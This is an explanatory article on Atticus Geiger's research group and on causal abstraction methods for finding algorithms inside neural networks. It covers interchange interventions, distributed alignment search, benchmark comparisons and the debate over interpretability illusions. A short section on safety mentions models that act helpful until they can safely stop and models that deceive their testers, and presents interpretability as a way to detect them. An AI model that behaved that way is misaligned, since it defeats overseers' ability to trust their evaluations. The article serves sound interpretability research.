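# The Pr(Ai)²R Group and Atticus Geiger's research on causal abstraction

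## The research group and the question it works on

The Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Pr(Ai)²R Group) is a small nonprofit whose members work remotely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Atticus Geiger founded it in October 2023, in the last months of a linguistics doctorate at Stanford University. Most of its work concerns when it is true that a neural network runs an algorithm that a person can follow. A network that adds numbers correctly may carry digits the way a schoolchild does, or it may use a quite different method that gives the same sums, and one cannot tell which from its answers alone.

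Geiger and his colleagues study this question experimentally. They write down a candidate algorithm, guess where in the network each of its steps happens, change the network's internal state there, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this procedure is called causal abstraction, and most of it predates the group.

### People, money and present status

In his CV, Geiger credits the group's start to a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, and dates the grant 2023 to 2025. Open Philanthropy also recommended a two-year grant of $737,000, awarded in September 2024, for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme, according to *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024), a grant notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.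 A copy of the CV from April 2024 already lists the earlier grant, so there were almost certainly two. The CV does not give the amount of the first.

Geiger came to the subject through the study of language. He earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then wrote his doctorate under Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard. His early papers examined whether neural networks reason systematically or only seem to. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) reported that standard networks failed to make logical generalisations even when their training data contained enough information to support them. *Relational Reasoning and Generalization Using Nonsymbolic Neural Networks* (*Psychological Review*, 2023) reported a more positive result, that networks with no built-in symbols could learn the relation of sameness and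 apply it to new items.

Both papers evaluated networks only by their behavior. Geiger began studying their internal workings in a 2020 paper with Kyle Richardson and Potts on how language models handle negation and word meaning. Geiger now cites that paper for the group's basic experiment.

Geiger worked with the same few co-authors from then on. Potts co-wrote most of the later papers. Icard joined for *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and has worked on the theory with Geiger ever since. Noah Goodman, who also mentored Geiger during the doctorate, co-wrote a 2022 paper on a method for training networks to contain a chosen algorithm. Zhengxuan Wu shared first authorship with Geiger on that paper and on a 2023 study that searched for algorithms in Alpaca, a language model far larger than the networks tested earlier. Wu is also first author of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for methods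 of controlling models. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it among Geiger's publications. Jing Huang led a 2023 test of whether plain-language explanations of single neurons are accurate, and then the 2024 RAVEL benchmark.

The best record of the group's membership is its main theory paper, which lists Geiger, Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan under the group's name. The CV also mentions remote internships for students in other countries.

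MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, lists *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) as a paper by its fellow Joseph Miller. The review, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has 29 authors, including Geiger. Sharing a paper with a fellow does not show that Geiger mentored at MATS, and the September 2025 version of *AI Interpretability*, MATS's list of mentors in the field, does not include Geiger.

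It is unclear whether the group is still active. Geiger signed the review under the group's name in January 2025. By that autumn, Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, was naming him as the researcher behind its work on "causal analysis", and he gave a guest lecture at Stanford for the company, which later published it in *Stanford Guest Lectures*. Geiger still described himself as "currently" the group's principal investigator in a copy of his website from 9 January 2026. A May 2026 paper lists Goodfire as his only affiliation. If the second grant ran for two years from its award, it ended in September 2026.

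The teaching has continued with a new interpretability course at Stanford in spring 2026, taught by Icard, Geiger, Zur and Huang. More than 200 people applied, and the slides and interactive notebooks are online. The 2024 grant was meant to pay for this sort of material, although the course page mentions no grant.

### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Every weight and arithmetic operation in a neural network is open to inspection, and together they account for everything it does. But as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, an account at that level gives a person no understanding. It is easy to invent a simple, understandable algorithm that seems to explain a network, but showing that the algorithm is a faithful simplification of that particular network takes work.

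In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Geiger (2024) used a simple example. An algorithm adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first computing the inner sum x + y and then adding z. On the base input 1, 2 and 3, the inner sum is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input 4, 5 and 6, the inner sum is 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input again with its inner sum replaced by the 9 from the source input, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

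Suppose a neural network also adds three numbers, and someone proposes that a group of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, holds x + y. The test is to run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record those activations, then run it on 1, 2, 3, overwrite the same activations with the recorded values, and let the computation continue. The network passes if it outputs 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference to the answer. An output of 15 would suggest that the activations hold the finished total, and an output of 9 would suggest that they hold just one of the three numbers.

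Passing one such test is weak evidence that the activations hold x + y. Here, activations that held y + z would also give 12, because the source's y + z is 11 and the base's x is 1. With a source input of 4, 5, 7 instead, the swap gives 12 if the activations hold x + y and 13 if they hold y + z. Much of the skill in this research lies in choosing pairs of inputs for which rival algorithms give different results.

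In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the lecture slides for the Stanford course, Geiger gives another version of this example, with the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm outputs 32. The network passes the test only if the same replacement inside it also produces 32, which is the wrong answer to 17 + 25. A network that had memorised its sums, with no separate carry, would not be expected to output 32.

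The swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and many researchers know it as activation patching. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, stressed that the new values are ones the network takes on for some real input. Adding noise to the activations, or pushing them in a chosen direction, does not guarantee this.

Comparing an algorithm with a network requires writing both in the same form, as a *causal model*. A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each (its mechanism) that computes its value from the others. The adding algorithm has five variables: three inputs, the inner sum and the output. A network has one variable for each activation, perhaps millions of them, and its weights determine the rules. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant,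 such as setting the inner sum to 9 regardless of x and y.

An *alignment map* then states which part of the network holds which variable of the algorithm, and how to translate the values of one into values of the other. (The word has nothing to do with "AI alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.) With those pieces the test becomes an equation, here in the notation of Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a paper of which Geiger is a senior author:

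$$\tau\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{L}, s, \pi_X)(b)\big) \;=\; \mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H}, \tau(s), X)\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level causal model, the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level one, the algorithm.
- $b$ is the base input and $s$ the source input, both in the form that the network receives.
- $X$ is a variable of the algorithm, such as the inner sum, and $\pi_X$ is the set of network variables that supposedly holds it.
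- $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, for instance the text "4" into the number 4.
- $\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, s, V)(b)$ is the output of a model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $b$ after an interchange intervention has set the variables $V$ to the values they take on input $s$.

We compute the left side by intervening on the network and then translating its output, and the right side by translating the inputs and then intervening on the algorithm. In the example, both sides equal 12. If they are equal for every base input, every source input and every variable of the algorithm, then on this test the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and in a precise sense the network runs it.

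Real networks seldom meet that standard, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A score of 1 means that the network gave the predicted output after every intervention tried. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. They trained GPT-2-small, a small language model, to judge whether a logical formula of the form "(A and B) or C" was true, and it was right 99.7% of the time. They then tested whether one early location in the network held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 0.78.

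That number could come from a noisy version of the right hypothesis or from a wrong hypothesis that often makes correct predictions. Here the hypothesis was wrong. On most of the inputs where it held, "A and B" was false, which reduces the whole formula to C. On those inputs, a location that tracked only C would seem to hold the full answer.

The theory also had a gap. Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons that also help store other quantities, so fixing those neurons' values overwrites everything they hold. In 2023, Riccardo Massidda, Geiger, Icard and Davide Bacciu extended causal abstraction to *soft interventions*, which replace a variable's rule with another rule instead of a constant. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues added "interventionals", which take the old rule as input and return an edited one, so that an edit can change one quantity and leave the others in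 the same neurons alone. With that addition, the theory covers most of the field's tools in one vocabulary, including distributed alignment search, the group's own method for finding variables spread over many neurons.

Researchers applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains before they applied it to AI. In those fields, many small variables combine into a few large ones, and experiments are expensive or impossible. In his 2024 talk, Geiger argued that neural networks suit the theory much better, because an experimenter can record, freeze or overwrite any part of a network and run it again. I find this the most persuasive part of the programme's case, though being able to experiment easily on a network doesn't guarantee that it contains a simple algorithm.

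### Why this might serve safety, and an objection

A model that is honestly helpful and one that acts helpful until it can safely stop may give identical answers in every test. But if they run different algorithms, reverse-engineering those algorithms might tell them apart. On the MATS page, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave applicants this safety argument for looking inside models.

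Geiger's own argument is more about method. In the 2024 talk he divided interpretability into three goals and argued that each has its own best tool. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations is best for *predicting* what the model represents or will do. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) are the standard methods to compare against for *controlling* a model, and he said he had yet to see a setting where editing activations was clearly better. Only the third goal, *understanding* a model, calls for causal abstraction. The division matters because success at one goal is easy to mistake for success at another. For example, a classifier that can read x + y off some activations shows that they contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

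He also demanded that researchers say in advance what would count as success. He had asked for benchmarks in 2023, and in 2024 he complained of "slipperiness" in parts of the field. He cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as an example of good conduct. It tested its interpretability hypotheses strictly and concluded that the work was very hard and probably not a viable way forward. His demand is more credible because he chose an example that was awkward for someone recruiting to the field.

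In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would start from concrete safety problems, use whatever methods worked, including simple ones, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The split has since become a standard way to map the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, treats "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research orientations, with the second aiming at complete mechanistic understanding.

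Geiger and the pragmatists both want benchmarks and think that researchers neglect simple baselines, but they disagree about what a benchmark should measure. A high IIA shows that an explanation is faithful to the network on the inputs tried, but a faithful explanation of how a model adds numbers may not make any model safer. A pragmatist would ask whether the explanation helped anyone catch or fix a fault that a classifier or a better prompt would have missed. Geiger could reply that a method can score well on a proxy task for the wrong reasons and then fail when conditions change, and that knowing the mechanism protects against this. That reply is reasonable, but it needs support from cases in which knowing the mechanism did protect someone, and toy arithmetic cannot provide such cases.

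The reviews of the field do not claim that such protection exists yet. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Geiger and colleagues wrote that progress in the field "promises to provide" greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues still found it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural testing misses, such as a model that deceives its testers.

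## Finding an algorithm inside a network

### The procedure and its first full use

Researchers start with a task that the model does well, because a model that mostly guesses may have no stable method to find. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that the small model GPT-2 answered only 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions correctly. When they looked for variables in stronger models, they kept only the examples that each model answered correctly.

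The next step is to write the hypothesis as a causal model. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that the network first computes the position of the right answer in the list, then looks up the letter printed at that position.

The researcher then builds pairs of inputs on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. The source question labels its options Q, R, S and T, and the second is correct. If the swapped activations hold the position of the answer, the network should output B. If they hold the letter, it should output R, and if they don't affect the answer, it should still output D. If the source question had also used the letters A to D, the first two hypotheses would both have predicted B, and the test could not have distinguished them.

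The researcher then chooses where to look. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of activations for each one. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. A location is therefore usually one token at one layer, and even a short prompt has hundreds of them. The researcher runs the interchange interventions and computes the IIA at each candidate location.

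Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, were the first to carry out the whole procedure. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were full of quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT judged 88% of new pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network. The algorithm they hypothesized was a tree that first compares corresponding words in the two sentences, then corresponding phrases, and finally the whole sentences.

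They tested one node of the tree at a time. For each node they took 1,000 examples, ran the swap on all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted output. For almost every node, BERT's largest group was sizeable and much larger than the LSTM's. This support is partial because the tree explained BERT only on those subsets.

The swaps worked at only a few of the locations tried, while probes (classifiers trained to read information off activations) could detect the relation between the two object phrases at nearly all of them.

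Testing every location would have taken too long, so Geiger and colleagues picked candidates by hand, mostly at the words that each hypothesis concerned. They would therefore have missed a variable stored at an unexpected token. They also swapped the entire list of activations at a location, so they could not isolate a variable that shared its neurons with other quantities.

### Distributed alignment search

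The sharing problem occurs even in a network with two neurons. Suppose such a network does the adding task by storing x + y along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6). On the base input 1, 2, 3, its state is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 4.2). On the source input 4, 5, 6, it is (0.6, 10.8). To get the total, the network multiplies the first neuron by −0.2 and the second by 1.4 and adds the results, which is equivalent to adding the two stored quantities.

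| What the researcher copies from the source | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| The first neuron | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| The second neuron | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
| Both neurons | (0.6, 10.8) | 15 |
| Only the part along (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

The algorithm predicts 12. No swap of neurons produces that answer, so a researcher who swapped only neurons would wrongly conclude that this network never computes x + y.

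Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run the base and source inputs and record the activations at the chosen location, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$, which describes the same states in new coordinates.
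4. Copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and leave the rest alone.
5. Rotate back, put the result into the network and let the computation finish.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching intervention, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula, where $m$ is a list with 1 for each coordinate to copy and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry:

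$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(m \odot R h_s + (1-m) \odot R h_b\big)$$

In the example, the right rotation turns the base state into (3, 3) and the source state into (9, 6), where the coordinates are the values of x + y and z. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (9, 3), and rotating back gives (3, 9). DAS finds the direction that holds x + y by starting from a random rotation and improving it over many pairs of inputs. The researcher still chooses the location and $k$.

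Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network they had trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike in being both equal or both unequal. They hypothesized that the network determines whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73.

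They then tried to break the variables they had found into smaller parts. This failed in the equality network, where the subspace for "the first two are equal" did not contain a separable record of the first object. But in a BERT model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", the subspace that seemed to hold this relation split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. So a perfect IIA for a relation between two things may mean only that the network has stored both things and has not yet compared them.

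### A price range in Alpaca

DAS leaves the researcher to guess $k$. For a location with 1,024 activations there are 1,024 possible sizes, each of which needs its own training run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed that guess with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the list of ones and zeros with a soft mask, whose value at coordinate $i$ is

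$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The mask is close to 1 between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ and close to 0 outside them. Because its edges are gradual, gradient descent can move the boundaries. The number $\beta$ shrinks during training, which sharpens the edges until the mask either includes or excludes each coordinate.

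Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The instruction was to answer "yes" if a price fell within a given range and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

| Variable that the algorithm computes on the way | Highest IIA |
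|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range itself, as a single unit | 0.72 |

A made-up pair of inputs shows how a swap can distinguish them. The base input asks whether $1 is between $2 and $6, and the source input asks whether $9 is between $3 and $7. Both answers are "no". The source's $9 is above its lower bound, so copying only that fact into the base run should change the answer to "yes". Copying the source's midpoint, or its whole range, should leave the answer at "no".

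The first two rows are compatible. The first algorithm specifies only one comparison and leaves the other to the final step, so it is an easier hypothesis to satisfy. Together, the two results suggest that Alpaca checks the price against each bound separately, much as a person would. When a random rotation replaced the learned one, the IIA for the two-comparison algorithm at a key location fell from 0.83 to 0.53, which is about chance.

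The alignment also generalized to changed prompts. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well on $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or replacing "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False", lowered the score only slightly, to 0.83. These results are better evidence for the alignment than the main scores, since a rotation that only fit its training examples should have failed on the changed prompts.

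Each variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. A yes-or-no fact needs only one dimension, so the subspaces probably contain more than the comparison itself.

### How a model keeps track of what Bob believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, with Geiger as last author, studied a much richer task. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains, or answer "unknown" if he has no way of knowing. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which got about 95% of such questions right.

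The proposed algorithm labels things by their order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. The model then needs two steps, which the paper calls *lookbacks*:

- In the *binding lookback*, the activations at the word "beer" hold an address, "first character, first object", together with a payload, "first drink". The question about Bob and the bottle produces a matching pointer at the end of the prompt. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, matches the pointer to the address and brings back "first drink".
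- In the *answer lookback*, "first drink" serves as a new pointer. It leads back to the same place in the story, and this time the model fetches the word "beer".

The model processes the story before the question, so it can't yet determine which drink it will need. Storing addresses allows it to select the drink after it processes the question. Carrying the word "beer" forward from the start would be simpler, but it would require selecting the drink in advance.

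The best test of this account copies activations from one story into another. Suppose that in the original story the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, which Carla has in her cup. In the source story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea, and beer never appears. Prakash and colleagues asked what was in Carla's cup in both stories, and copied the activations at the last token from the source run into the original run. When they copied at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That makes sense only if the copied activations held "first drink" rather than a particular word. When they copied after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then it had already retrieved the word.

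This evidence does not depend on DAS. To isolate subspaces, the researchers trained a mask over directions computed beforehand, and they got the same results when they copied the full list of activations, which required no training. The stories are very simple, though, with two characters and two objects, and the account is less certain when one character can see the other. In that case, a third lookback seems to retrieve information about the character being watched, but the researchers could not determine from two-character stories exactly what it retrieves.

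Other studies have found simpler structures. In 2023 Curt Tigges, Geiger, Neel Nanda and a colleague found that language models represent whether a text is positive or negative largely along a single direction. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to show that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

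### Directions, neurons or sparse features

DAS is one of several ways to divide activations into parts. The simplest is to treat each neuron as a part and train a mask that selects the relevant ones. The most popular alternative to DAS in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many thousands. An SAE needs no hypothesis or labels, so it appeals to researchers who don't yet know what to look for.

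*RAVEL* (2024) compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. Each method had to change one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its continent. A version of DAS trained on both requirements at once did best. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) then ran the country and continent test on four publicly available SAEs. The SAEs struggled to match raw neurons, and none came close to DAS.

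*MIB* is the broadest comparison. Its search for variables covered arithmetic, two sets of multiple-choice questions, the *RAVEL* facts and a task about who receives an object in a sentence. It tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model on every task. The table gives selected IIA scores in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

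| Variable | Model | DAS | Raw neurons | SAE features | Whole activation list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the right answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
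| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS usually scores highest, but for the letter of the right answer, copying the whole activation list at the best layer scored 99 or 100, slightly above DAS in some models. No method convincingly located the carry. Gemma's scores were at chance and Llama's were not much better, so these models may not use the schoolbook algorithm. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledged that the carry might exist in a form that no rotation can isolate.

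DAS has an advantage on this benchmark because it trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The comparison between SAEs and neurons is fairer, since both use the same kind of trained mask and differ only in what the mask selects from. SAE features did no better than neurons, and usually did worse. SAEs are meant to find better units than neurons, so this is a poor result for them, at least for concepts that researchers can already name.

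Geiger's explanation is that an SAE learns only from activations observed while the network runs normally. It is trained to find features that reconstruct those activations well. Its training includes no information about how intervening on a feature changes the output, which is what DAS learns from.

Learning features without interventions can't be the whole reason SAEs do poorly. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes another method that learns its features this way, by modelling the local shape of different regions of activation space. With a trained mask on top, it consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on *MIB* tasks and often rivalled the supervised ones. The kind of features SAEs look for may therefore also be part of the problem. The rotation in DAS has limits too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers an open competition built on *MIB*,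 reports substantial improvements from methods that can bend activation space as well as rotate it.

### The cost of searching

Running a single swap is now easy with pyvene, an open-source library built by Wu, Geiger and others at Stanford. A researcher specifies the location and type of an intervention, and the library carries it out. It also includes Boundless DAS and a tutorial version of the equality experiment.

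Deciding where to look takes the most computation, because DAS has to train a new rotation for every candidate location. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) ran a full DAS search on Gemma-2 2B that covered two variables, 26 layers and ten subspace sizes, for a total of 520 combinations.

One solution is to train a network to do the searching. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Geiger's group, used a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output configures another computation. The hypernetwork selects the tokens where a concept is located and constructs the subspace to swap there. This method achieved the best results then known on *RAVEL* with Llama3-8B. But such a powerful network might insert new information into the model instead of finding what was there, and Sun and colleagues describe design choices meant to reduce that risk.

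PLOT, a method from Cornell University rather than Geiger's group, avoids most of the training. It records how intervening on each variable in the algorithm changes the algorithm's output over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each candidate location in the network. It then matches the two sets of records using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch. The search can start with whole layers and then continue within the promising ones.

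On multiple-choice questions, PLOT alone came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search. Chang and colleagues also used PLOT to choose locations and then ran DAS only there. This was about as accurate as the full search and about 20 times faster, and on a binary addition task it was about 3.6 times faster. Starting with whole layers is risky because swapping a whole layer changes every variable stored there at once. In the two-neuron network, copying the whole state gives 15, and only the finer swap gives 12.

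## Checking that the finding is real

A high IIA shows that a set of swaps had the effects a hypothesis predicted. The hypothesis can still be wrong, and several groups, including Geiger's co-authors, have explained how this can happen.

### A middling score

Part of a middling score may be noise, since IIA is an average over the swaps the researcher ran. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a standard bound to this error. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, the true score lies within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the measured one with 95% confidence. Estimating a score to within 0.05 therefore takes about 740 swaps, and estimating it to within 0.02 takes about 4,600. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also supplies. The choice of swaps matters too, because swapping a tenth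 of an explanation's variables at a time is a much less demanding test than swapping half.

More swaps cannot fix a hypothesis that is right for some inputs and wrong for others. The example from Li and colleagues had this problem. GPT-2-small judged formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", and one location scored about 0.78 on the hypothesis that it held the final answer. Suppose the location actually holds only C, and that A, B and C are all false in the base input, while A and B are true and C is false in the source input. The source's answer is "true", so the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the output to "true". But the swap copies only C, which is false in both inputs, so the output stays "false".

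When "A and B" is false in both inputs, every swap passes. In this experiment, A, B and C were each true about half the time. At those rates, a location that held C perfectly and nothing else would score 13/16 (about 0.81) on the wrong hypothesis, which is close to the measured 0.78.

Li and colleagues' method, which they call bucketing, finds such a pattern without anyone having to guess it:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
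2. Run the swap between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link the two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.
3. Search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and see what it relies on.

In the logic task, the buckets separated inputs by whether "A and B" was true, so the hypothesis needed a variable for "A and B". DAS then found that variable almost perfectly at one location and partially at an earlier one. A second round of bucketing at the earlier location separated the inputs by A. Together the two rounds recovered the whole tree of steps and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", a different computation that always gives the same answers.

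The method also works on models not trained for the purpose. In one test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered questions about individual entries in a list of ten people filling containers. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right entry by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions, and the good bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three entries or the last one. The model must also rely on something else for entries in the middle of the list.

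But a high score within a bucket is good evidence only if the bucket includes swaps that should change the output. When Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city, the overall IIA was 14.3%, but buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities each reached about 98%. The expected answer after any swap between two English-speaking cities is "English", which the model would have given anyway. Li and colleagues rightly concluded that the subspace does not represent language in general.

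In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain a network by splitting its inputs among several simple algorithms, learning which one describes the network on each input. Researchers can then choose whether to explain more inputs or to explain fewer inputs more faithfully.

### A subspace that works for the wrong reason

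A swap can also have exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 0 + 1 \times x = x$.

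Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1:

- The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).
- Along (1, 1, 0), the two states differ by (2, 2, 0).
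- Adding that difference to the base state gives (3, 2, 1).
- The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

The output is what a researcher would expect from swapping the direction that stores $x$. The swap took information about the source from the first neuron and put it into the second, which passed it on to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small. They used unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The right next word is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to look for that information in the MLP of layer 8 and in the running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. The MLP processes each token separately, and earlier work had found it unimportant for this task. They measured how far each swap moved the model's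 preference towards the wrong name, where 100% means that the preference for the right name has vanished.

| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the running list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
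| The whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the running list, all three swaps have similar effects, but in the MLP, the effect mostly disappears without the disconnected part, and copying everything does nothing useful. These results already came from new names and sentence templates, so testing on fresh data did not expose the problem. Replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers was more revealing, because the researchers could still find a direction that worked, and it had an even stronger effect.

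Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They run the same test on the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by removing the disconnected part of its direction. This part lies in the space of changes that cannot affect the output. Without it, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct neuron fails the test too.

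Their other objections concern the experiments. They take an IIA of 4.2%, for a model that does the task correctly over 90% of the time, to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. They also point out that a large measured shift in preference can have a trivial effect. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a shift of about 50% but does not change the answer. Finally, they object that in another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting.

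The two sides agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran DAS on the name task and got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running list. The two sides disagree about whether a pathway counts as part of a network's mechanism if its effects normally cancel out. Wu and colleagues compare the three-neuron network to computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in so small a network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the "good" and "bad" directions. They reply that in a language model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also think a 47% shift matters, since three such components together could change the answer.

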